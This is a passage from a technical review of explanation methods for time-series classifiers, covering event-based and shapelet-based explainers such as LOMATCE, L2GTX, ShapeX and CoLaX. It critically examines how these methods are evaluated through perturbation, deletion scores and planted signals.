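| Peak | Time, height | Step 4, height 3 |
| Trough | Time, height | None |

Their method explains a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset. It extracts the events from every test series, groups similar events into clusters, and counts how many events from each cluster a series contains. A decision tree then learns to reproduce the classifier's predictions from these counts. On four datasets, the trees' predictions matched those of two neural networks on 84% to 89% of series.

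The resulting rules look simple but can be misleading. One labels a heartbeat "normal" if it has more than 12.5 rises "from time 70 to 71", but only one rise can start at step 70. Thirteen rises need a fall between each one and the next, so their starting points must span at least 24 of the 96 steps. The times in the rule give only the average position of a cluster that covers a large part of the beat.

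### LOMATCE

Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2025), in *LOMATCE*, use the same events to explain single predictions. LOMATCE follows LIME's plan but changes the inputs to the surrogate:

1. Make altered versions of the series by replacing randomly chosen segments with zeros, the segment's own mean, the mean of the whole series or random values.
2. Give each version z a weight π(z), calculated as in LIME but with dynamic time warping as the distance from the original.
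3. Extract the events from all versions and cluster each kind of event separately. The clustering algorithm, k-means, needs to know how many clusters to form, and LOMATCE chooses the number that separates the events best.
4. Count how many events from each cluster appear in each version.
5. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the classifier's output from these counts.

The surrogate is a ridge regression, which minimises

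Σ π(z) · (f(z) − β · n(z))² + λ · ‖β‖²

Here n(z) is the list of event counts, β holds one coefficient per cluster, and f(z) is again the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to versions that keep a tall peak and 0.3 to versions that lose it, and nothing else affects the probability. If the regression includes a constant term, the peak's cluster gets a coefficient of about 0.6. Finally, LOMATCE highlights the events in the original series that belong to the clusters with the largest coefficients.

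Adaptations of LIME score the segments they remove. LOMATCE uses segments only to generate varied perturbed samples, so a badly placed boundary doesn't determine which patterns the explanation can describe. A rise lasting three time steps and one lasting sixty can both be units of explanation.

Replacement values still cause a problem, because they create new events. Setting the middle three values of 4, 5, 6, 5, 4 to zero gives 4, 0, 0, 0, 4. This removes the peak but adds a steep fall and a steep rise. If the classifier's output changes, the lost peak and the added fall and rise are all possible causes. They tend to occur in the same altered versions, so the regression has little basis for separating their effects.

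The choice of replacement affects the fit. In *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives*, Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024) tested a preliminary version of the method on 100 series from each of two datasets. On the heartbeat dataset ECG200, the average fit was 0.76 with zeros and 0.67 with means. On GunPoint, it was 0.64 with zeros and 0.44 with means. Mekonnen and colleagues take this as a sign that zeros may preserve the model's local behaviour better. But the two scores come from different data, because each measures how well the surrogate fits the altered series made with that replacement. Zeros may produce outputs that are easier to fit, whether or not they resemble the classifier's response to real heartbeats.

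Mekonnen and colleagues also compared the final version of LOMATCE with Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP, and report that it found the relevant parts of a series better than these methods on some datasets. In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies*, Mekonnen (2025) more cautiously calls it competitive and only occasionally better than LIME and SHAP. Its main advantage is therefore probably the form of its explanations. "A tall peak at step 40" tells a reader more than a high score at step 40, even if both point to the same place.

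### From single predictions to a class

Researchers have built class-level explanations from explanations of single predictions in several ways. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023) projects the attributions of many series onto a common map, where a user can pick out interesting series, alter them and see where they move. Skandali (2026), in *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*, uses voting to combine the segments of individual series into one set for a whole dataset or class. Shared segments work well only if the series are aligned, since a spike at step 40 and a spike at step 55 may fall into different segments.

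L2GTX combines events instead. It randomly samples 15 or 30 series per class, explains each one with LOMATCE, and keeps only the most important clusters from each explanation. It then builds the class-level explanation in four stages.

Two recordings may each have a cluster of similar peaks, so L2GTX merges clusters of the same kind whose average events are close together. The user sets a percentile p, and a higher p merges more clusters. If the sample yields 100 clusters of peaks, about 75 remain at p = 25 and about 6 at p = 95.

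**Scoring.** Let M be a table with one row per recording and one column per merged cluster, which holds the LOMATCE scores. The importance of cluster j over the whole sample is

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Mᵢⱼ| )

**Choosing recordings.** L2GTX selects a limited number of recordings that together cover the important clusters. At each step it takes the recording that adds the most importance from clusters not yet covered. The scoring and selection rules come from SP-LIME, a procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues designed to pick a few representative predictions for a user to inspect. Suppose three recordings have these scores:

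| | Peak | Fall | Trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Recording 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Recording 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Importance | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Recording 1 comes first because it covers 1.63. Recording 2 would then add nothing new, so recording 3 comes second.

L2GTX summarises each cluster that the chosen recordings cover by giving the mean and standard deviation of the events' timing, and of their duration for rises and falls or their height for peaks and troughs. A summary might read "a peak at step 42 ± 3 with a height of 2.1 ± 0.4".

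The selection rule counts a cluster as covered only if its score in a chosen recording is positive, but the importance formula ignores signs. A kind of event that always lowers the score of a class can therefore rank as highly important and still not appear in the summary.

### Results on six datasets

Mekonnen and colleagues tested L2GTX on a convolutional network (FCN) and on one that adds an LSTM (LSTM-FCN). They measured global faithfulness, which is the average R² of the LOMATCE surrogates for the chosen recordings. R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that a surrogate reproduces.

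| Dataset | FCN, p = 25 | FCN, p = 95 | LSTM-FCN, p = 25 | LSTM-FCN, p = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 (heartbeats) | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| GunPoint (hand movements) | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.617 | 0.638 |
| Coffee (spectra of beans) | 0.683 | 0.678 | 0.617 | 0.608 |
| FordA (engine noise) | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.618 | 0.627 |
| FordB (noisier engine data) | 0.675 | 0.673 | 0.661 | 0.655 |
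| CBF (three artificial shapes) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.519 | 0.502 |

Including the intermediate settings of p, the averages range from 0.502 to 0.832. At 0.502, the surrogates leave about half of the variation unexplained. The network with this average classified nearly every CBF series correctly, so an accurate classifier is not necessarily easy to describe with event counts.

The R² scores hardly change between p = 25 and p = 95. L2GTX fits the LOMATCE surrogates before it merges any clusters, so the merging can't affect these scores. They therefore can't support Mekonnen and colleagues' conclusion that L2GTX can compress its explanations into a few clusters without losing faithfulness.

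Merging could affect the score only by changing which recordings L2GTX chooses, and the experiments left little or no room for that. L2GTX chose as many recordings as were sampled per class. If it chooses separately for each class, it always takes all 15 or 30, and p makes no difference. If it chooses from the pooled sample, as the published algorithm implies, it takes 15 of 30 recordings on a small dataset with two classes. Merging can then change which 15 it takes, but the score is still only the average of their original fits. In either case, a summary too vague to be useful, such as "a peak at step 50 ± 30", could score as well as a precise one.

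A proper test would use the class summaries to predict the classifier's output for new recordings. The decision tree of Mekonnen and colleagues was tested in this way. Its 89% agreement on ECG200 is a more meaningful result for a class-level explanation, even though two thirds of the heartbeats belong to one class, so always guessing that class would also score fairly well.

The published evaluation of L2GTX also doesn't compare it with other methods. Mekonnen had planned to do this by measuring how much the classifier's performance drops, but the evaluation contains only the faithfulness scores and two case studies. In one case study, both networks relied on positions 210 to 240 of the coffee spectra. The explanations associated Robusta with high peaks there and Arabica with lower peaks and troughs, which agrees with earlier chemical research. This makes the explanations plausible, but it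 doesn't show that they describe the networks better than a simple saliency map would.

L2GTX is also slow on long series, mostly because LOMATCE clusters the events from many altered versions of every recording. L2GTX handles only series with one channel, and Mekonnen and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work.

### Time is still one of the parameters

L2GTX was developed partly because patterns shift in time, but it still describes each event by its absolute time. A spike of height 3 at step 40 is the pair (40, 3), and the same spike at step 55 is (55, 3), a Euclidean distance of 15 away. A small bump of height 0.5 at step 41 is only 2.7 away from the first spike. If the distance uses the parameters on their original scales, the clustering will group the first spike with the bump before grouping it with the second spike. Rescaling the parameters would reduce this effect,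 but two identical spikes would still differ in time.

If L2GTX merges the two spikes, its summary places a peak at step 47.5 ± 7.5, although neither recording has a peak at step 47.5. The summary is still better than the averaged saliency map because it shows one peak and preserves its height.

The two case studies avoid this difficulty. Each series in ECG200 contains a single heartbeat, and each position in a coffee spectrum corresponds to a wavelength rather than a time, so position 220 is the same wavelength in every spectrum. Neither dataset shows how L2GTX performs on recordings that begin at an arbitrary point in the cycle.

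Leaving time out of the clustering would put the two spikes in the same cluster, but it would remove information that some models need. The surrogate receives only counts, so without the time parameter it couldn't distinguish a peak followed by a trough from a trough followed by a peak. Measuring time from a landmark, such as the tallest peak in the recording, would preserve the order if every recording has a clear landmark. Another option is to compare whole stretches of the series, in which the order of the values is part of the pattern. *Implet* (2025) does this by clustering similar subsequences to build its group-level explanations.

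## Recurring shapes and their context: ShapeX and CoLaX

A shapelet is a short shape whose presence in a series helps tell classes apart, such as the tall spike of a heartbeat or a sharp turn in a recorded gesture. An algorithm finds shapelets in the data, whereas people defined the rises and peaks in L2GTX in advance. Classifiers have used shapelets as features since 2009, and several recent explainers use them, or similar subsequences, as the units of explanation.

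### Finding a shape wherever it occurs

An algorithm looks for a shapelet by sliding it along the series and comparing it with the stretch of equal length at each position. For the shapelet 1, 3, 1 and the series 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, the Euclidean distances at the four possible positions are 3.2, 3, 0 and 3. The smallest is 0, and it would still be 0 if the recording had begun one step earlier or later. The smallest distance to a given shapelet therefore means the same thing in every series, just as a column in a table means the same thing in every row.

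Sliding handles shifts in time but not changes in length. The series 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 contains a slower version of the same peak, but its smallest distance to the shapelet is 1.4. The smallest distance also doesn't show how often the shape occurs, because it is 0 whether the series contains one perfect match or two.

### LASTS and Implet

Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer*, used subsequences to explain single predictions with rules. Their method, LASTS, works as follows:

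1. An autoencoder compresses the series into a short code and can rebuild a series from any such code. For one dataset, 128 time steps become two numbers.
2. LASTS samples codes near the original, rebuilds the series and queries the classifier. It narrows the search until it has the closest series that the classifier puts in a different class.
3. It generates 500 more series around that one, close to the boundary between the classes, and the classifier labels them.
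4. It finds the subsequences that best separate these labels, records which series contain which subsequences, and fits a decision tree.

In an example with artificial shapes, the resulting rule labels a series "bell" if it contains a certain rising stretch and "not bell" otherwise. Such a rule can show that a shape's absence mattered, which a saliency map can't do because there is nothing in the series to highlight.

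LASTS also draws a saliency map from the difference between the series and its closest counterexample. On 15 datasets, these maps did about as well as SHAP's on deletion and insertion tests, and on 14 of them they varied less than SHAP's between similar series. The rules matched the classifier's label for 91% to 100% of the generated series they covered. But the autoencoder smooths away much of the noise, so the rules can miss fine detail that the classifier uses.

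Implet also explains a trained model's predictions through subsequences, but ShapeX and CoLaX first learn a small set of shapes for the whole dataset and then locate them in each series.

### How ShapeX builds an explanation

ShapeX trains its shapelets once per dataset and then explains any number of predictions with them.

**Learning the shapes.** At each position, ShapeX multiplies a shapelet's values by the values of the series underneath and adds up the products. This is the same operation as a filter in a convolutional network. It then converts the totals for all shapelets into activations that add up to 1 at every time step. Training adjusts the shapelets so that their activations predict the class label. Two further terms keep each shapelet close to the stretch it matches best and discourage the shapelets from resembling one another. (The published formula for the last term, max(0,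 δ − similarity), would actually penalise shapelets for being different, so it is probably a misprint.)

An activation measures how well a shapelet fits compared with the others, rather than how well it fits on its own. If two shapelets have totals of 2 and 0, their activations are 0.88 and 0.12, and totals of 12 and 10 give the same activations.

For each shapelet, all time steps with an activation above a threshold form one segment, so two separate occurrences of the same shape belong to the same segment and share a score.

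To remove a segment, ShapeX replaces it with a straight line between the values at its two ends. The segment 2, 6, 9, 5, 4 becomes 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, which avoids a sudden jump at the edges. But a steady rise such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is already a straight line, so it stays unchanged and gets a score of zero, even if the classifier relies on it.

ShapeX runs the classifier with different segments removed and calculates each segment's Shapley value. To reduce computation, it considers only combinations of segments that are connected in time. It scores each time step by dividing the absolute value of its segment's Shapley value by the segment's length. Because the absolute value removes the sign, the map doesn't distinguish evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it.

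### How well ShapeX finds planted shapes

*ShapeX* introduces four artificial datasets with 800 time steps per series. In two of them, the class depends on how many times a shape occurs, and in the other two it depends on which kind of shape occurs. The planted shapes are either as tall as the background wave or taller. The fifth dataset consists of about 92,500 heartbeat recordings for detecting atrial fibrillation, with the tall spikes marked as the correct answer. These are the AUPRC values for a transformer:

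| Explainer | Count, equal height | Count, taller | Kind, equal height | Kind, taller | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.363 | 0.436 | 0.147 | 0.310 | 0.418 |
| Dynamask | 0.325 | 0.351 | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.328 |
| TimeX | 0.369 | 0.444 | 0.248 | 0.380 | 0.472 |
| TimeX++ | 0.368 | 0.639 | 0.242 | 0.390 | 0.660 |
| ShapeX | 0.641 | 0.811 | 0.610 | 0.679 | 0.723 |

All the methods did better when the planted shapes were taller. *ShapeX* concludes that TimeX and TimeX++ tend to highlight unusual values instead of informative shapes. That fits the results, but the datasets also suit ShapeX, because it looks for recurring shapes and those define the classes. ShapeX didn't lead on every measure. On the two datasets in which the kind of shape matters, TimeX had a higher AUP, at 0.630 to 0.396 and 0.889 to 0.426.

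A broader test covered 112 real datasets for which the truly important time steps are unknown. It removed time steps, starting with those each method ranked lowest, and measured how well the classifier still separated the classes. ShapeX had the best average at every share of steps removed, though no method was best on every dataset.

The quality of the shapes matters much more than how ShapeX removes them. Replacing segments with zeros instead of straight lines lowered the AUPRC on heartbeats only from 0.723 to 0.709. Using shapelets from ShapeFormer, a shapelet-based classifier, lowered it to 0.472.

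### What the causal argument assumes

*ShapeX* also argues that its scores reveal causes and not just correlations. It treats keeping or removing a segment as an intervention, like giving or withholding a drug in a trial. The effect of interest is the average change in the classifier's output when the segment is present, given which other segments are present. The proof shows that this average equals the segment's Shapley value under three assumptions:

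- Whether the explainer keeps a segment doesn't depend on what the classifier would output in either case.
- Every segment has some chance of being kept and some chance of being removed, whatever the other segments.
- The effect of one segment doesn't depend on whether the others are present.

The first two assumptions hold automatically, because the explainer decides what to remove. The third is false for many classifiers. For example, if a classifier needs two shapes to recognise a class, removing one has no effect once the other is gone. If the third assumption were true, a segment would contribute the same amount whichever other segments were present, and occlusion would give the same score as a Shapley value with far fewer queries.

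The proof doesn't need the third assumption, because it defines the effect as the average change over combinations of segments, which is also the definition of a Shapley value. The result would hold for fixed windows or random groups of time steps too, so it doesn't show that shapelets make an explanation more causal. The result also covers only how the classifier responds when segments are replaced with straight lines. A high score on a heartbeat spike shows that flattening the spike changes the output, but it isn't evidence of what causes the disease.

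Restricting the combinations weakens the result further. *ShapeX* acknowledges that the average then covers only segments connected in time, so it can differ from the full Shapley value.

### One shape under different trends

The same spike in heart rate may be alarming during sleep and normal during exercise. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) argues that explainers should account for such context, and that existing ones largely ignore the rest of the series when scoring each shape.

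This criticism is only partly right. When ShapeX removes a spike, the classifier still receives the surrounding series. If removing the spike lowers the predicted risk from 0.9 to 0.2 in a sleeping patient but leaves it unchanged during exercise, the spike scores highly in the first case and not in the second. ShapeX ignores context only in its matching step, which uses just the values under the shapelet, and CoLaX changes this step.

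CoLaX learns shapes much as ShapeX does, but it also trains a second network that reads the whole series. This network compares each part of the series with a few stored context patterns, which represent typical backgrounds, and condenses the series into one summary. The summary and the context patterns then adjust the activation A of shape k at time t:

adjusted activation = wₖ · A · (1 + α · cₜ)

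The weight wₖ lies between 0 and 1. CoLaX calculates it from the summary, so the same shape can have a high weight in one series and a low weight in another. The value cₜ, also between 0 and 1, is higher at times when the series clearly resembles one of the stored patterns, and α sets how much cₜ matters.

Suppose a spike has an activation of 0.6, with α = 0.5 and cₜ = 0.4. If the summary of a resting patient's series gives the spike's shape a weight of 0.9, the adjusted activation is 0.9 × 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.65. If the weight is 0.3 for an exercising patient's series, the adjusted activation is 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, only the resting patient's spike becomes a unit.

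Unlike ShapeX, CoLaX treats each continuous stretch above the threshold as a separate unit, so two occurrences of a shape can get different scores. It bridges removed segments with straight lines and calculates Shapley values from the original classifier's outputs. The second network therefore affects which stretches CoLaX tests but doesn't directly score them.

If the exercising patient's spike falls below the threshold, it scores zero without CoLaX ever testing it. If the classifier wrongly raises the alarm at every spike, even during exercise, the explanation could then leave out the spike that caused the false alarm.

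### Results with and without context

Zhang and colleagues used the datasets from *ShapeX*. The table compares the AUPRC of ShapeX, CoLaX and a version of CoLaX that learns one weight per shape and uses it for every series.

| Explainer | Count, equal height | Count, taller | Kind, equal height | Kind, taller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeX | 0.641 | 0.811 | 0.610 | 0.679 |
| CoLaX | 0.933 | 0.977 | 0.723 | 0.920 |
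| CoLaX, fixed weights | 0.284 | 0.785 | 0.660 | 0.819 |

CoLaX had a higher AUPRC than ShapeX on all four datasets, with the largest gain on the first, from 0.641 to 0.933. Implet scored between 0.174 and 0.525 on the four datasets. On heartbeats, CoLaX's AUPRC lead was much smaller, at 0.741 to 0.723, and ShapeX did better on the other two measures, AUP (0.840 against 0.765) and AUR (0.696 against 0.674).

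Removing the global context altogether lowered CoLaX's AUPRC on the first dataset from 0.933 to 0.290. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that local patterns alone are not enough. But ShapeX uses only local patterns and scored 0.641 on the same data, so the drop probably also reflects how much the rest of CoLaX depends on the global context.

CoLaX scored 0.586 on that dataset when random signals replaced the learned context, twice its score with no context. It still scored 0.888 when random shapes replaced the learned ones. The learned context clearly helps, since neither random signals nor fixed weights matched it, but some of the gain over the stripped-down version must come from something else.

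The datasets also don't directly test the idea that motivated CoLaX. Their classes depend on the number or kind of planted shapes, not on whether a shape appears during a rising or a falling trend. A count does involve the whole series, because a second occurrence changes what the first indicates about the class. A direct test would plant the same bump in series with different trends, let it determine the class under only one of them, and confirm that the classifier had learned the difference.

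### Small shifts in time

An explainer that finds a shape wherever it occurs should produce nearly the same map when the whole series shifts by a few steps. Zhang and colleagues shifted series by one to five steps, kept only those whose predicted class stayed the same, and compared the top-ranked time steps before and after. The average overlap was 0.72 after shifting, where 1 means the two sets are identical, compared with 0.88 after adding noise and 0.84 after making the series taller or flatter.

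Some of the loss of overlap after a shift is harmless, because a correct map should move with the shape. If the top-ranked steps form a single run, moving it by the same distances gives an average overlap of about 0.95 for a run of 100 steps and 0.77 for a run of 20. The result of 0.72 may therefore come mostly from this movement or reflect real instability, depending on how many steps the comparison included. Moving the first map by the same number of steps before comparing would have shown which.

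### Shapes that come from the data

ShapeX and CoLaX only need to query a classifier to explain it, but they first learn their shapes from labelled series, using the true labels and not the classifier's outputs. Suppose two machines differ in both the shape of a knock and a faint background hum, and a classifier relies on the hum. The learned shapelets may well capture the knock instead, since it predicts the label too. The hum then never becomes a unit, so it can't receive any credit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shapes learned independently of the classifier can miss features that only the classifier uses, including spurious ones, which are often what a user most wants to find.

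LASTS avoids part of this problem because it chooses its subsequences to separate the classifier's own labels. ShapeX could do the same by training on predicted labels, though an accurate classifier's predictions would nearly match the true labels.

An experiment in *ShapeX* shows that the method's test scores depend little on the classifier. One variant used the shapelets' activations directly as the saliency map, without querying the classifier, so its map can't explain the classifier however well it matches the ground truth. Its AUPRC was 0.698 on heartbeats, compared with 0.723 for the full method, and 0.610 on the first artificial dataset, compared with 0.641. The full method had a much higher AUR on heartbeats (0.696 compared with 0.385), but some of that gain may come from giving all the steps of a segment the same score.

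The scores also hardly changed when *ShapeX* explained different models. On heartbeats, its AUPRC was 0.723 for a transformer, 0.720 for a convolutional network and 0.721 for an LSTM, while Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.418 to 0.504. *ShapeX* attributes this stability to the method's ability to preserve true causal relationships. The three networks may rely on the same spikes, but an explainer that mostly describes the data would be just as stable.

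The distinction matters for ECG5000, another set of heartbeats. Zhang and colleagues found that ShapeX's shapelets responded mainly to the last ten or so of the 140 time steps, whatever the type of beat. They consider this a fault because resizing all beats to the same length can distort the ends, and they prefer CoLaX's focus on medically meaningful waves. They note that this comparison concerns the explainers' internal networks, not the classifier.

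Yet when Spinnato and colleagues explained why ROCKET labelled one of these beats normal, their saliency map highlighted only the last readings. The generated abnormal beats differed from the normal ones mainly in those readings, which were much lower. If a classifier relies on the end of the recording, an explanation that highlights the medically meaningful waves is less accurate, even though it is more reassuring.

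One way to remove the mismatch is to build the shapes into the classifier. *INSHAPE* (2026) does this with continuous, non-overlapping stretches that it selects separately for each series, so the explanation uses the same stretches as the prediction. This requires a new classifier, so it can't explain one already in use.

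## Whether the tests can be trusted: perturbation, planted answers and human readers

Most comparisons of explainers for time series rely on deletion tests or planted signals. A deletion test alters series the same way occlusion does, so unrealistic inputs can distort both the test and the explanation.

### Training the classifier on corrupted data

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a remedy from research on images, removes the top-ranked parts from both the training and the test data and trains a new model, which learns to expect the gaps. But the new model may use different evidence from the original. Suppose both the spike of a heartbeat and the wave after it reveal a disease, but the original classifier uses only the spike. An explanation that highlights the spike is correct. A classifier retrained without spikes would learn to use the wave and stay accurate, so the explanation would seem to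 have failed.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, raise this objection and propose a different procedure, InterpretTime:

1. Train the classifier on partly corrupted series. For each batch, draw a share between 0% and 80% at random and replace that share of the values with noise, in blocks of one to seven time steps. The noise has mean 0 and variance 1, like the normalised data.
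2. Explain the trained classifier's predictions.
3. Replace the values with the highest positive attributions with the same kind of noise, a few more each time, and record the relative fall in the predicted probability.
4. Plot this fall against the share of values replaced. The area under the curve is the explainer's score, and higher is better.

The training data contained noisy gaps, so noise in the test should no longer be out-of-distribution. The procedure also ignores negative attributions, so it avoids removing opposing effects that cancel each other out.

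Turbé and colleagues tested six explainers with three networks on three datasets. Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations. These are some of the scores on FordA, the engine noise data:

| Network | Shapley sampling | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (both directions) | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.207 | 0.181 |
| Convolutional | 0.499 | 0.485 | 0.247 | 0.214 |
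| Transformer | 0.650 | 0.438 | 0.272 | 0.248 |

KernelSHAP was barely better than a random ranking here, and in four of the nine combinations it was worse.

The noise used in training only approximately matches the noise used in the test. In training, it falls on short blocks at random positions, so some of the evidence usually survives. The test applies it to whatever the explainer ranked highest, which may be one long stretch containing all the evidence.

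InterpretTime also restricts which classifiers can be tested. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, object that it rules out already-trained classifiers. A hospital checking explanations of its existing model would have to train a new one on noisy data, and the new model might use different evidence. Turbé and colleagues raise this same concern about retraining against ROAR. The procedure suits neural networks best, because they learn in batches and can receive fresh noise in each batch. A classifier such as MiniROCKET, which typically fits a linear model to the whole training set at once, would need many corrupted copies of every series.

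### When every corrupted series ends up in one class

Serramazza and colleagues applied InterpretTime, without its noisy training, to MiniROCKET and three neural networks. As the noise increased, all four classifiers assigned every series to the same class. The explainers' scores were then almost equal, and the ranking from the original study did not reappear. This shows what happens when people use noise on classifiers trained without it, but it is not a fair test of the full procedure.

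Their solution is to run the test with six kinds of replacement value: zeros, two averages and three kinds of noise. For each explainer, they average the results from only the replacements where it beats a random ranking by at least 15%. On their artificial data, only the zeros and the averages met this threshold. Papadeas and colleagues also skipped the noisy training and used several replacements.

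Selecting replacements in this way makes weak explainers look better than they are. A replacement may fail to distinguish an explainer from a random ranking because either the replacement or the explainer is bad, and this method drops the replacement in both cases.

The choice of replacement can also change which explainer scores best. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) compared 16 replacement strategies. They gradually replaced the top-ranked values, up to about three quarters of each series, and counted how many predictions changed at some point. The table shows three strategies for the 3,601 training series of FordA. "Gradients" is the simplest gradient-based explainer.

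| Replacement | Gradients | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, single time steps | 1,744 | 2,029 | 1,743 |
| Zeros, whole stretches | 1,743 | 1,807 | 1,743 |
| Abnormally low values, whole stretches | 2,088 | 1,639 | 2,049 |

Occlusion did best when the replacement values were zeros and worst when they were abnormally low. Schlegel and Keim advise against relying on a single strategy. They name KernelSHAP as the best explainer overall, although it performed close to random in the tests by Turbé and colleagues.

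In Schlegel and Keim's results for FordA, the number of changed predictions is repeatedly 1,743 or 1,744, for every explainer except occlusion and with many different replacements. The smaller of the two classes has about 1,754 training series. On FordB, a noisier version of the same data, the recurring number is 1,777, and the smaller class has about 1,774 series. The network most likely assigned nearly all heavily corrupted series to one class, so only the predictions for the other class changed. A random ranking would probably have produced the same counts, but Schlegel and Keim did not include one.

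### Good scores for one class, none for the other

A replacement value can resemble one of the classes. Suppose a classifier labels pump recordings "running" or "idle", and an idle pump gives readings near zero. The classifier gives each label it assigns a probability of 0.9. Replacing the two most important readings of a running pump with zeros, one at a time, lowers the probability of "running" from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, while replacing the two least important ones leaves it at 0.9.

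The degradation score compares these two orders of removal. It is the average gap between the probabilities after removing the lowest-ranked and the highest-ranked steps:

DS = (1/m) · Σ (P_lowest first − P_highest first)

The sum runs over the m removals. For the running pump, the score is (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. For the idle pump, zeros replace readings that were already near zero, so the probability of "idle" stays at 0.9 in both orders and the score is 0. This would happen even if the classifier relied on one particular quiet stretch and the explanation highlighted exactly that stretch. With equal numbers of both recordings, the explainer's average score is 0.3, which hides the difference between them.

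Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for such differences in four real datasets. They applied five explainers to two networks, using up to 300 test series per class. They replaced up to half of each series with zeros, other constants, noise, local averages or inverted values.

They also propose a score that penalises differences between classes. For two classes, it is

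adjusted DS = average DS − ½ · |DS₁ − DS₀|

If both classes contribute the same number of series, this is the lower of the two class scores. For the pump, it is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The adjusted scores therefore also let us recover the higher class score. The table shows this for occlusion on the InceptionTime network, with zeros as the replacement values.

| Dataset | Average | Weaker class (adjusted score) | Stronger class |
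|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer (chip production) | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

In all three datasets, nearly the whole average comes from one class, even though the explainer, the network and the replacement value are the same for both classes. Baer and colleagues found that the replacements with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes.

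The class proportions can then determine the result. In Wafer, 89% of the test series belong to one class. Evaluating the series in their natural proportions would give an average of about 0.48 if the common class is the stronger one and about 0.07 if it is the weaker one.

The best constant also varied. For the explainer and network in the table, the adjusted score on FordB was −0.074 when the replacement was −1.5, 0.015 when it was zero and 0.039 when it was 0.5. Baer and colleagues suspect that classifiers learn to associate certain values with certain classes, so replacing "important" values with those values can even strengthen a prediction. In support, they cite Schlegel and Keim as finding that, on most datasets, no strategy changed more than about 60% of predictions. However, that limit held only on FordA. The best combination changed 95% of predictions on FordB and nearly all on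 a set of electrical devices.

These results alone can't show whether the test is at fault. The explainer might really be worse at explaining one of the classes.

### Planted answers and deletion scores disagree

To separate these possibilities, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, built data with known answers. Each series was 150 time steps of random noise with one signal planted at a random position. The signal was a raised level, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend.

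Both classes had the same kind of signal. The only difference was that class 1's signal was twice as strong as class 0's in four datasets and twice as long (60 steps instead of 30) in the other four. Baer and colleagues explained two networks with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They scored each explanation by a normalised AUPRC, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, and by the degradation score after replacing as many steps as the signal covered.

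AUPRC favoured class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score favoured class 0 in six. The table shows one of the clearest reversals, for a ResNet and sine waves of different strength, with zeros as the replacement values.

| Explainer | AUPRC, weak wave | AUPRC, strong wave | Degradation score, weak wave | Degradation score, strong wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.219 | 0.357 | 0.511 | 0.043 |
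| Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
| Occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |

The degradation scores suggest that all three explainers work well for weak waves and poorly for strong ones, but the planted answers show the opposite. Across individual series, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, depending on the dataset and class, so neither measure is a good predictor of the other.

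The pump example doesn't explain this reversal. A series without its wave resembles a weak wave more than a strong one, so zeros should affect class 0 less, but they affected it more. Scattered zeros also break up a smooth wave, and the network may respond to the breaks. The experiments show that the disagreement occurs even in very simple data, but not why it takes this direction.

Differences in length complicate the comparison, because the test replaced 60 steps in one class and only 30 in the other. They can't explain the results on datasets where only the strength differed.

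Serramazza and colleagues also found that the two tests ranked explainers differently. Their artificial series had eight channels of 500 steps, with the evidence planted in 5% of the cells. For one network, they compared dCAM, an explainer designed for a particular type of convolutional network, with four model-agnostic ones. dCAM matched the planted answer best, with an average precision of 0.396 against 0.154 for the runner-up, feature ablation. But feature ablation had the best deletion score, 0.667, while dCAM scored 0.393, about the same as a random ranking (0.391).

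### What a planted answer can't prove

When two measures disagree, the one with a known answer isn't necessarily more trustworthy, because researchers who plant a signal know where the classes differ but don't know what the classifier uses.

With *xaitimesynth*, researchers no longer have to write their own generators for such data, and sharing a tool makes their studies easier to compare. A user chooses a background, such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal pattern, and adds a different signal for each class. The software records where each signal is and can score any attribution against that position. Besides AUPRC, it offers simpler measures, such as the share of attribution inside the planted window and whether the highest score falls there.

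The paper clearly states its main assumption, which is that an accurate classifier probably uses the planted signal if that signal is the only difference between the classes. This fails if generating the data accidentally introduces another difference.

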